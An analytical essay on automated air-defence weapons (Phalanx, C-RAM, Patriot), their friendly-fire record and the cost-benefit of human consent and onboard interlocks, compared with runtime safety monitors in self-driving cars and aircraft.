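A ship's crew controls its deck guns by cable, so an enemy has no radio link to jam, but the crew may not have enough time to respond. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on most US Navy warships, can fire without waiting for anyone. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, says that the Navy's close-in guns exist for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". Of all weapons in service, Phalanx should therefore be the most likely to support the case against confinement.

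### From search to kill

In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles. Warships had defences against piloted aircraft but very little against small, low-flying, unmanned missiles. General Dynamics designed the Phalanx gun to defend ships against such missiles, and the US Navy put the first production guns aboard the carrier Coral Sea in 1980.

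NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes how the gun engages a target. A search radar on top of the mount turns 90 times a minute and detects an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles. Software starts a track, compares it with threat rules and gives it a priority. At about 5 miles, a second radar with a much narrower view locks on. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, though other published figures are closer to 1 mile.

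The second radar then follows both the target and the gun's own bullets. The computer measures the gap between them and shifts the aim to close it. Phalanx treats the target as destroyed when it disappears from the radar, or when it suddenly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. The gun then moves on to the next threat, and it can track six at a time.

Phalanx has two firing modes. In manual mode the software recommends firing, but the gun fires only if an operator fires it, so there is a consent interlock. In automatic mode the gun fires by itself unless the operator stops it. Bode and Watts cite researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who point out that such a supervisor has only a time-restricted veto.

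### Rules that an engineer can read

According to NavWeaps, Phalanx ignores an object unless it is getting closer to the ship, could still turn and hit the ship given its heading and speed, and is moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum. The operator can adjust these speed limits.

All three are arithmetic on radar measurements. The official descriptions are less detailed but consistent with this. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as performing its own search, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, and mentions no training on data. The original design is also decades older than the neural networks that now recognise objects in video. On this evidence, Phalanx's missile defence is rule-based.

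The current version of Phalanx, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' data sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)*, lists an automatic tracker with the camera. Such a tracker may or may not contain a trained network, but Phalanx was shooting down test missiles long before it had such a tracker.

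Firing at machine speed therefore doesn't require machine learning. Phalanx is good evidence that a ship can lose its last chance to defend itself while waiting for approval. But it gives little reason to think a learned component must be free to fire, because navies have achieved that speed for four decades with rules that an engineer can read.

Phalanx does not read the transponder signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, so a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could pass all three tests for a target. If the crew lowers the minimum speed to catch slow drones, the gun may fire at helicopters too.

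A different limit restricts where the gun may point. Software and mechanical stops prevent it from firing into its own ship's structure, but they protect only that ship. A mechanical stop is about as simple as an interlock can be, since it needs neither radar nor target identification.

### How many seconds a person gets

Suppose that radar detects a missile at distance *R*, that the gun must stop it by distance *r*, that the missile flies at speed *v*, and that aiming and firing take *s* seconds. Then:

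decision time = (*R* − *r*)/*v* − *s*

A missile travelling at 300 metres per second and detected at 5 kilometres takes 15 seconds to come within 500 metres. Assuming that aiming and firing take 4 seconds, 11 seconds remain for everything else. At 900 metres per second, the missile covers the same distance in 5 seconds, which leaves 1 second. An onboard check is fast enough in either case. If it takes five milliseconds, the faster missile moves 4.5 metres during the check.

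The detection distance matters as much as the speed. At the 10 nautical miles that NavWeaps gives for the search radar, the picture changes:

| Detected at | Decision time at 300 m/s | Decision time at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 11 seconds | 1 second |
| 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) | 56 seconds | 16 seconds |

The longer figure for the slower missile roughly fits US Navy training material, which allows less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it. In practice, a ship may detect the missile later, for example if the missile appears from behind an island.

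The harm that a consent interlock can do also has an upper limit. Suppose a person needs 3 seconds to approve a shot and the missile is detected at 5 kilometres. There is time for approval if the missile is slower than 4,500/7, or about 640 metres per second. Above 4,500/4, or 1,125 metres per second, the gun is too late whether or not it waits for a person. Waiting for approval therefore loses the shot only between those speeds. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, some supersonic missiles cover half a mile to a mile per second (about 800 to 1,600 metres), so some fall inside that range and others above it. Against the fastest ones, a navy needs a weapon with a longer reach, such as SeaRAM, which puts short-range missiles on a Phalanx mount.

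An operator has less time for each missile when several arrive together. If two slow missiles are detected at once at 5 kilometres, one operator has 5.5 seconds for each. With two fast ones, the operator has half a second for each, which is too little time to decide.

On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the American destroyer Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. If the missile was flying at 300 metres per second, it was then a little over 5 seconds from impact, too late for anyone to usefully start assessing it.

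But a crew can start assessing the threat before those last seconds. In a US Navy training scenario, the officer on watch follows a suspicious aircraft for some minutes, concludes from its radar signals that it is about to launch a missile, and orders an attack at long range. Phalanx fires at whatever gets past the outer defences. By then, someone can already have decided that the ship is under attack and switched the gun to automatic, much as an Aegis commander chooses a program for the expected threat.

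Governments can describe such an arrangement in confusing ways. Bode and Watts quote a British minister telling Parliament in 2014 that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". They also quote British doctrine, under which the gun, in automatic mode, can destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". Both statements can be true if switching to automatic counts as authorisation, but then that single authorisation covers every shot until somebody switches the gun out of automatic mode.

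### What went wrong with Phalanx

The gun's known accidents have quite different causes.

| Year | Ship | What happened | Mode or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | USS Antrim | Wreckage from a target drone bounced off the sea into the ship and killed a civilian instructor | The gun hit the right target, but very close in |
| 1987 | USS Stark | Two Iraqi Exocet missiles struck the ship; 37 sailors died | Phalanx was on standby and never fired |
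| 1989 | USS El Paso | Phalanx fired again at a target drone that was already falling; rounds hit USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer | The gun still treated the drone as a threat |
| 1991 | USS Jarrett | Four rounds hit the battleship Missouri; nobody was hurt | Automatic mode; the gun aimed at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting decoys that Missouri had released |
| 1996 | Yugiri (Japan) | The gun shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target; both crew ejected | Manual mode; an officer ordered fire too soon |

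An operator with time to look might have prevented the accidents involving El Paso and Jarrett. But on Yugiri an officer approved the shot while the aircraft was still in the gun's firing zone. The Stark case supports the critics, since far more people died because Phalanx didn't fire than because it did. But that comparison rests heavily on one event, and the crew had left the gun on standby because it expected no attack. A ship that had switched the gun to automatic in time would have kept its defence without any change to the software.

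The accident with Missouri also shows that the pointing stops do not protect other ships within range. Phalanx can hit a missile reliably at up to about 1,500 metres, but its bullets carry 5,500 metres, and Missouri was about 5,000 metres away. A no-fire sector around the battleship would have blocked the burst. At that distance, a 270-metre ship spans about 3 degrees of the horizon, so a sector with a 5-degree margin on each side would have covered about 13 degrees, a little over 4 per cent of the gun's 300-degree field of fire. The gun would have needed a reliable position for Missouri, and it would have been unable to fire at any missile approaching through that sector.

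### The version that defends bases on land

In 2004 the US Army asked for a way to stop the rockets and mortar shells hitting its bases in Iraq. It got Phalanx guns mounted on trailers, known as C-RAM (for "counter-rocket, artillery and mortar"), and sent the first ones there in 2005. The gun is still in service. CENTCOM's *5-5 ADA (31st ADA BDE) C-RAM Live Fire Exercise* (2025) shows an air-defence brigade firing it in August 2025.

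A base is more crowded than the open sea, with helicopters overhead and often a town beyond the fence, so the Army changed the ammunition. A shipboard round is a solid metal dart, whereas a C-RAM round explodes by itself at about 2,300 metres if it has hit nothing. This onboard interlock still works after the round has left the barrel and protects people on the ground from falling rounds, but it doesn't protect a helicopter at 1,000 metres.

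C-RAM also uses other radars. Defense Industry Daily describes how they detect a shell in flight and how software then predicts its path, sounds an alarm for the soldiers below and passes the target to the gun. A mortar shell has no engine and cannot turn, so a few radar measurements are enough to calculate its whole path, including where it will land. Helicopters do not fly like that, so a rule about the shape of the path separates the two very well, again without a trained network.

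Accounts differ on whether a person approves each shot Phalanx fires. Raytheon's 2006 brochure *Land-Based Phalanx Weapon System* lists fire control "with manual override", which suggests that an operator can stop a shot but need not approve each one. Paul Scharre has described a stricter arrangement, in which software marks no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft and an operator also gives final approval. Phalanx has both modes, so different units may well have used it differently.

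An operator usually has time to approve a shot at a mortar shell. In a made-up example, a shell flies for 25 seconds. If the radars need 5 seconds to work out its path, the gun needs 4 to aim and fire, and hitting the shell in the last 2 seconds is too late, the operator has 14 seconds to decide. A rocket fired from nearby would leave much less time. A blocked shot is also less serious than it would be at sea, because the alarm has already sent soldiers to shelter, while a ship's crew can't get out of the way.

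The record of interceptions is patchy:

- In 2008 a spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, credited C-RAM with defeating 105 attacks, as NavWeaps reports.
- In Afghanistan it reportedly shot down 70 per cent of the rockets and shells fired at the bases it protected.
- In August 2021 attackers fired five rockets at Kabul airport. Defense Daily reports that C-RAM hit one, three landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside without doing any harm.

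C-RAM's interception rate in Kabul looks like one in five but could be one in two, because there is no reason to shoot at a rocket that will miss. The larger figures are hard to check. Taiwan dropped the idea of buying the system in 2020, reportedly after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation test data existed. C-RAM is not publicly known to have shot down a friendly aircraft, although near misses would seldom become public.

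### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile, also classified objects by rules about their speed, height and path. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed all three people aboard.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British inquiry found several causes. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much broader than the Iraqi threat required, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery was also still waiting for communications equipment that would have shown it the wider air picture. The inquiry thought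 the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had held fire.

Soon afterwards an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a Patriot radar had locked on to him. He fired a missile and destroyed the radar. Nobody died, but the army lost the radar because American pilots no longer trusted its air defences. Defenders of confinement have this sort of military loss in mind.

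In Scharre's account of the second shootdown, on 2 April, the battery had kept its launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost, so that they could not fire automatically. Then a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, probably a false track caused by interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", thinking that the crew would still have to decide whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once and shot down a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby.

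In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, explained why such rare errors had mattered. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the task force judged all nine engagements successful. Over the same period coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. With a million chances, an error rate of two in a million could produce two shootdowns. Patriot's mistakes were very rare relative to the number of sorties, but two of the eleven targets it hit were friendly.

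The task force observed that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to make that possible. Bode and Watts acknowledge that air-defence failures led to some tactical changes, but find no deeper reassessment of whether to keep adding automation.

More human control does not remove the danger of friendly fire. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier Truman in the Red Sea after the cruiser's crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected. The cruiser also fired at a second jet and narrowly missed. People gave the orders to fire, and the Navy's investigation blamed, among other causes, the crew's poor grasp of the situation and its weak training alongside the carrier.

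### People who watch instead of aiming

In the Second World War, an American gunner using the Navy's Mark 14 sight followed the enemy aircraft himself, and the sight corrected for how far the aircraft would move before the shells arrived. Faster aircraft and missiles then cut the time available, and navies and armies automated one task after another. Bode and Watts trace this history to argue that the operator's job has become both minimal and impossibly complex. The operator has almost nothing to do until the software is wrong, and must then identify the error within seconds.

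In the 1940s, before Phalanx existed, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had British servicemen watch a clock hand and report unusually long jumps, a task modelled on watching radar. Their performance dropped noticeably within half an hour. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, found that automation had turned operators into monitors without giving them the skills for that job. He warned against trusting the machine uncritically and wanted much deeper training.

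Requiring an operator's consent before firing doesn't ensure that the operator checks the target. If the software is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who approves everything will look competent for a long time, and crews will conclude from experience that checking is pointless. Exercises with deliberate false tracks could help, because they would make errors common enough for crews to expect them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but the British inquiry found that its training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

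Bode and Watts base their argument on detailed studies of systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, so their cases show how supervision fails but not how often. One case is relevant to jamming as well as speed. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The Iranian commander who accepted responsibility said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors for approval, and had ten seconds to decide.

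By that account, the unit had lost its communications link, and its human operator had almost no time to decide. He was supposed to hold fire without approval, but nothing physically prevented him from firing. An interlock that required a second key from headquarters would have saved the airliner. It would also have kept the unit from firing at a real cruise missile whenever communications failed, and Iran was expecting an American attack that night.

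### Where learning would add something

Rules about speed and heading work for missiles and shells because very little else moves like them. Small drones are harder to identify this way because a quadcopter and a large bird can have similar speeds and radar echoes, and both can turn, slow down or circle. Operators can use radar to tell them apart because spinning rotor blades shift the echo's frequency in a faster pattern than beating wings do. But these patterns are faint at long range or among trees, and a gliding bird barely produces one.

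Training on examples could help here. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 birds and 20 hostile drones pass a site, and that a rule about speed and size selects 10 per cent of the birds and 90 per cent of the drones as targets. A gun using only this rule would fire at 100 birds and 18 drones. Adding a camera with a neural network that rejects 95 per cent of those birds and keeps 90 per cent of those drones would reduce this to 5 birds and about 16 drones. The gun would waste 95 fewer bursts on birds but let about two more drones pass.

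In that arrangement the network receives only targets that the rule has already passed, so it can only prevent shots. If it wrongly rejects a drone, the drone could hit a fuel store, but the network's errors cannot make the gun fire at an airliner that the rule excludes.

Recent products combine machine learning with different degrees of human control. The US Army ordered SMASH 2000L rifle sights from the Israeli company Smart Shooter in 2025. The soldier marks a drone and holds down the trigger, and the computer-vision sight delays the shot until it predicts a hit. Bullfrog, a machine-gun turret from the Texan company Allen Control Systems, finds and tracks drones with cameras and trained software, and its maker has presented it as a system in which a person approves fire. Ukraine's LITAVR interceptor waits for its pilot to press a button. Backers of the Ukrainian turret Sky Sentinel said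 in 2025 that it aimed and fired at attack drones with almost no human involvement.

None of these examples shows how well the recognition works among birds and decoys. A fair trial would need to include many hours of ordinary sky as well as drones, because a test in which every flying object is a target can't measure false alarms.

Recognising a drone also doesn't reveal whose it is. Both armies in Ukraine have flown the same Chinese quadcopters, and even a perfect image classifier would give the same answer for each. Defenders need other information, such as a coded signal from their own drones or a list of where those drones are flying, and jamming can interfere with both. Decoys create a similar difficulty, because a cheap drone without a warhead may look exactly like an armed one. Shooting at both may be sensible if the ammunition is cheap.

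Slow targets also leave more time. An FPV drone flying at 120 kilometres per hour takes about 28 seconds to get from 1 kilometre away, where it is seen, to 50 metres, where it must be stopped. Aiming and firing take the same 4 seconds, which leaves an operator about 24, more than twice as long as with the slower missile detected at 5 kilometres. For a single drone in open country, then, learning is useful and there is time for a consent interlock. The fast missile leaves too little time for a person to respond, but there is also little need for learning against it.

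Both difficulties can occur together. If the drone comes over a treeline 200 metres away, the same calculation leaves half a second. If ten drones appear at 1 kilometre, one operator has less than 2.5 seconds for each. This gives the critics a real example of a learned component that is useful for choosing targets when there is no time to ask an operator. American policy already exempts some supervised defences of bases and vehicles from its special review of autonomous weapons.

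Even so, such a gun can have onboard interlocks. Fixed stops can keep the barrel from pointing at the soldiers' own positions, a limit on target speed can exclude jets, and a limit on target height can exclude most other aircraft. A person can switch the gun to automatic for the minutes an attack lasts. A mistake will often kill a bird or destroy a quadcopter. The greater danger is to whatever is behind the target, because a gun that fires low at a drone also fires towards the ground, and ordinary machine-gun bullets do not self-destruct when they miss.

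## When an interlocked weapon stays competitive

An interlock that stops wrong engagements will usually stop some correct ones too. It leaves an armed force better off if the wrong engagements it prevents would have done more harm than the correct ones it blocks would have done good. How often that happens depends on the interlock, the software behind it and where the weapon is used.

### A break-even rule

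Suppose that a learned component proposes *n* correct engagements and *w* wrong ones. The interlock blocks a share *a* of the correct engagements and a share *b* of the wrong ones. (Here *a* counts the shots blocked, not those let through.) A correct engagement is worth *V*, which includes whatever harm the target would otherwise have done, and a wrong one costs *C*. Then:

value without the interlock = *nV* − *wC*

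value with the interlock = (1 − *a*)*nV* − (1 − *b*)*wC*

The interlock adds value when *bwC* is larger than *anV*, so it pays when:

*C*/*V* > (*a* × *n*)/(*b* × *w*)

The right-hand side is the number of good shots the army gives up for each bad one it avoids.

In an example with invented figures, a machine-learned system proposes 100 engagements, 90 correct and 10 wrong. An onboard interlock, such as an area limit, blocks 5 per cent of the correct ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The army gives up 4.5 correct engagements to avoid 6 wrong ones, so the interlock is worthwhile if a wrong engagement does more than 0.75 times as much harm as a correct one does good. An interlock that requires consent, when jamming often cuts off contact with whoever gives it, blocks 50 per cent of the correct engagements and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The army then gives up 45 correct engagements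 to avoid 9 wrong ones, so this interlock is worthwhile only if a wrong engagement does more than five times as much harm as a correct one does good.

Jamming alone could explain the difference. Suppose half the requests never reach the operator, who approves every correct proposal that arrives and rejects four in five wrong ones. The interlock then blocks half of the correct shots and 90% of the wrong ones. With a perfect link, the same operator would block no correct shots, so the interlock would be worth using even if a wrong engagement did very little harm.

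A broken link stops good and bad proposals alike. When *a* equals *b*, the interlock is worthwhile only if *C*/*V* exceeds *n*/*w*. But above that ratio the weapon does more harm than good, and the army should not use it.

This favours a mixed design, in which the operator decides while the link works and onboard limits take over when it fails. With the same figures, the weapon gives up 2.25 good shots to avoid 7 bad ones, and the break-even ratio drops to about 0.3. But the enemy can then cut the operator out of the decision by jamming the link, and might do so wherever it has placed decoys.

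The rule also applies to each additional interlock. The onboard interlock lets through 85.5 correct proposals and 4 wrong ones. If the jammed consent interlock blocks the same shares of these as it would of the original proposals, it blocks another 43 good shots and fewer than 4 bad ones, so adding it is worthwhile only if preventing one bad shot is worth more than about 12 good ones. An army that compares the consent interlock with no interlock at all, rather than with the onboard interlock alone, will overestimate its value.

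Better recognition software makes any interlock harder to justify. If the component proposed 98 correct engagements and 2 wrong ones, the onboard interlock would break even at about 4 instead of 0.75. This strengthens the critics' case, provided that recognition improves against the enemy's current decoys and not just in tests.

Many people would refuse to put a number on the harm of a civilian's death, but they can still use the rule in reverse, to work out what an army's choice implies about that harm. An army that removes the onboard interlock in the first example is acting as if a wrong engagement does less than three-quarters as much harm as a correct one does good, and its commanders can be asked whether they believe that.

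### A ship, an empty front and a crowded sky

The table keeps the same two interlocks and changes only the mix of correct and wrong proposals.

| Situation | Correct to wrong proposals | Onboard interlock pays above | Consent interlock pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship under missile attack | 99 to 1 | 8.25 | 55 |
| Empty front line | 90 to 10 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Airspace full of friendly aircraft | 9 to 2 | 0.375 | 2.5 |
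| The same ship on a quiet patrol | 1 to 9 | 0.009 | 0.06 |

Only the ratio for crowded airspace comes from a real record. In 2003, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules by hand, but the same arithmetic applies to any software that proposes targets.

For a ship under attack, neither interlock is likely to do more good than harm. Thirty-seven sailors died on the Stark, and 176 people died in the airliner shot down near Tehran. Even if every correct shot saved 37 lives and every wrong one killed 176, a wrong shot would do about 4.8 times as much harm as a correct one prevents, which is below both thresholds. An onboard limit that blocked 1 per cent of good shots instead of 5 would have a threshold of 1.65, so it would be worth having. A ship's interlocks therefore have to allow nearly every good shot, which a consent interlock can't do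 when the crew has a second or two to decide.

On a quiet patrol, almost everything the software proposes is a mistake, so even the poor consent interlock is worth having. This supports keeping Phalanx in manual mode until the crew expects an attack, provided someone then switches it to automatic in time, which nobody did on the Stark.

Along a front line that civilians have left, most wrong engagements hit decoys, wrecks or puddles, and the army loses only a drone. If the drone is worth a fiftieth of the truck it was meant to destroy, *C*/*V* is 0.02 and neither interlock is worth using. But *C* is an average over all wrong engagements, so a few serious ones can raise it sharply. If one in ten hits the army's own soldiers, and commanders would forgo destroying 20 enemy trucks to prevent each such strike, *C*/*V* rises to about 2. The onboard interlock is then worth using, but the consent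 interlock still isn't.

A narrower interlock, which only stops a drone from attacking on its own side of the front, would do better. It might block 1 per cent of the good shots and prevent nine in ten attacks on friendly troops. That would give up 0.9 good shots to avoid 0.9 attacks on friendly troops, or one good shot per attack avoided, when each such attack is counted as being as bad as losing 20 good shots.

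In crowded airspace, even a consent interlock that loses half the good shots could be worthwhile, because a wrong shot can kill a friendly crew. But the assumption that an operator stops 90 per cent of wrong shots is generous, since the crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire. If an operator had prevented only one of the two shootdowns, the threshold would rise from 2.5 to 4.5. If there had also been enough time to approve nine in ten missile shots, it would fall to 0.9. Two shootdowns are far too few to estimate any of these numbers reliably, but they suggest that an operator's judgement matters as much as the time available.

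### What a monitor costs a self-driving car

Armed forces rarely, if ever, publish *a* and *b* for their weapons. The nearest measurements come from runtime assurance, where engineers have tested how much a monitor slows the machine it protects.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed the monitor in *Perception Simplex* for self-driving cars after reviewing fatal crashes. The most common fault was that the software failed to detect an obstacle. Their test car used Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, whose neural networks find and label objects. A separate program searched the readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams, for places where the surface rose too steeply to be road. Engineers can work out in advance which obstacles this program is certain to detect and from how far away. If the program finds something in the car's path that the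 networks have missed, it applies the brakes.

The guarantee holds only below a certain speed. If the monitor is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *D*, takes *L* seconds to react and can slow the car by *r* metres per second every second, the highest safe speed is:

*v* = √((*rL*)² + 2*rD*) − *rL*

For the simulated car, this limit was 17.7 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour, which implies that *D* was about 21 metres. The lidar had a range of 100 metres in clear air. If detection of obstacles had been guaranteed at that full range, the limit would have been about 39 metres per second. A car that kept to the lower limit would give up more than half of the speed its sensor allowed on every journey, whether or not the networks made a mistake.

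In 2,400 simulated runs, the car approached a stationary vehicle at different speeds and from different distances. Some runs removed the vehicle from the network output that the monitor received, to imitate a missed detection. The monitored car did as well as one that braked from the start when it was below the speed limit, but crashed more often above it. When the networks missed the vehicle, the monitor could stop the car but not steer it past.

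Bansal and colleagues also compared the car with and without the monitor when the networks had no injected fault. The monitor caused some extra braking but had "minimal impact" on speed. The test was gentle, because the car started at 1 metre per second and the obstacle was 50 metres ahead in the next lane. The monitor's obstacle detection took 7 milliseconds on average and 38 at worst, while one stage of the networks' processing averaged 69.

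On real lidar recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo, the program missed none of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison had flagged 163 possible misses, but the researchers inspected them by hand and attributed nearly all of them to inaccurate labels in the data. They used only clear-weather scenes, and many of the obstacles were the same vehicles in successive frames, so the true miss rate could be higher.

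### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Four years later, some of the same researchers judged the design more harshly. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) write that it can cause "substantial performance degradation" even when the learned component has made no error. The monitor has no data on lane positions, so it may brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

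Their answer is to let the monitor use the learned component's lane markings. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and obstacle position. To imitate a missed detection, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

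| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a crash | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned component alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

The next-lane runs also contained a missed detection, so they do not measure performance without faults. They are still a fair test of needless intervention, because the missed obstacle was harmless and the car was right to keep going. In the break-even rule, *b* was 100 per cent for both monitors, while *a* fell from 90 to 30 per cent. If nine in ten missed obstacles were harmless, this would lower the break-even ratio from 8.1 to 2.7.

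Either ratio would be acceptable for a car, since a serious crash is far worse than eight needless stops. For a weapon, the same improvement could decide whether the interlock is worth keeping. A gap as wide as the one between one and seven completed routes would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Still, the researchers placed the obstacle close to the car's lane to provoke the monitor and ended a run once emergency braking had stopped the car, so the 90 per cent is not a rate for ordinary driving.

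Safety standards normally forbid monitors from relying on learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor can use such outputs and keep its guarantee if they come from a function that neither feeds the one being checked nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition when the monitor checks obstacle detection, because neither detector uses the other's output. Software that prepares images for the obstacle detector does not meet it, because one error there could cause errors in both the detector and its monitor.

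The car is less safe than before if lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error makes the car act unsafely, *f*₂ the same chance for an obstacle error, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. When both functions are wrong, the chance of unsafe behaviour is:

learned component alone: *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂

Perception Simplex: *f*₁

Synergistic Simplex: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

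With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 92, 20 and 56 per cent. The researchers treat double failures as outside the guarantee of either design. How often they happen depends partly on the sensors, which both functions share. Fog or low sun could spoil both functions at once, even though neither passes its errors to the other. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the sensors work.

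By the same test, a drone could use a learned map-matching program to check that it is inside its permitted area only if its target recogniser neither used the program's position estimate nor helped to calculate it.

In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor can also respond to a dangerous plan by reporting the broken limit to the planning software and requesting another plan, rather than simply overriding it. In a separate simulator, nuPlan, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its own lane. A circling drone could do something similar. If its interlock refused a truck outside the permitted area, the drone could look for one inside instead of wasting the sortie. A ship's gun can't do this, because it has to stop the particular missile that is approaching.

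Repeated attempts, though, make it more likely that a wrong proposal gets through. If an interlock stops 60 per cent of wrong proposals, its errors are independent, and the component makes three wrong proposals in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is 78 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce this risk.

### Interfering as little and as late as possible

A monitor can also interfere less by predicting better. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the usual requirement that engineers prove the fallback controller safe beforehand. The fallback controller generates a sequence of commands that begins with the main controller's proposed command. The monitor simulates the result and accepts the sequence only if it ends in a state from which the machine will stay safe. The monitor stores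 the last sequence it accepted, and the machine follows that sequence if the next one fails the check or the check takes too long.

One test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards the far side, so that all of them would have met in the middle. The comparison system used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that recommends turns for one pair of aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the comparison system let two pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near-collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the comparison system failed again, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just above its limit.

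With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the original sent the aircraft on wide detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart, so it changed their routes much less. Across these cases, the better monitor prevented more collisions and interfered less, so an interlock's *a* does not have to rise with its *b*.

That result depends on an accurate model of how every aircraft will move. Mehmood and colleagues had one because they simulated and controlled all the aircraft. A weapon's interlock has no such model of an enemy missile or a civilian driver, but it does have one of the weapon itself. A drone could therefore apply the method to its own flight and continue an attack only while it still had a checked path away from the target.

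The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) limits interference by waiting to act. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting the system accepted.

A 1995 study tested what pilots would regard as interference by having them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery is free of nuisance if the system starts it less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a dive like the unconscious student's, which averaged about 900 feet per second, the aircraft loses about 1,350 feet in that time. The system also does not interfere during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots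 can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

The student's rescue in May 2016 is the save that Hobbs and colleagues document in detail. It is strong evidence that the system can work in service, and it happened in a real flight, unlike the car and F-16 experiments, which used simulators. One rescue does not give a rate, so calculating *a* and *b* for Auto GCAS would require counting all the aircraft it saved, the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily.

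Auto GCAS rarely interferes with what pilots want to do, because it acts only in situations that an alert pilot would avoid. Some weapon interlocks have the same advantage. A mechanical stop that keeps a gun from hitting its own ship blocks almost no shots the crew would want to take. A limit on attacking vehicles along a public road can also block attacks the crew would want to make, because vehicles that should be attacked and vehicles that should not use the same road.

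### Identity and shared errors

All these systems enforce physical distances, which is enough to prevent a car from colliding. Bansal and colleagues show that reaching a destination without hitting anything requires knowing which space is occupied, but not what occupies it. They could therefore leave object recognition out of the monitor, which made the monitor simple enough to analyse.

A weapon cannot treat every object alike, because it has to hit some of them. The proof for the car requires that no obstacle overlap the destination, but a weapon's destination is an object, and it may have a bus beside it. The drone's position does not show whose truck is below it. The low overhead of a distance monitor therefore does not indicate how much overhead an identity check would add. These experiments did not include a verified method for checking identity.

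The second weakness is that an interlock may make the same mistake as the component it checks. In the CARLA tests, the learned component and the monitor both used lidar. Bansal and colleagues give typical figures in which haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. For their simulated car, that would lower the safe speed from 64 kilometres per hour to about 44 in haze and 13 in fog. If the car did not detect the fog and kept to the clear-weather limit, the monitor would miss obstacles when the networks were also likely to miss them.

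Errors that the targeting system and the interlock share reduce *b* in the break-even rule. Suppose half the wrong engagements come from sensor faults that also fool the onboard interlock. The interlock then stops 30 per cent of wrong engagements instead of 60, and the break-even ratio doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. In Patriot's second shootdown, the track was probably false, so an interlock that took the target's height and speed from it would probably have been checking an object that did not exist.

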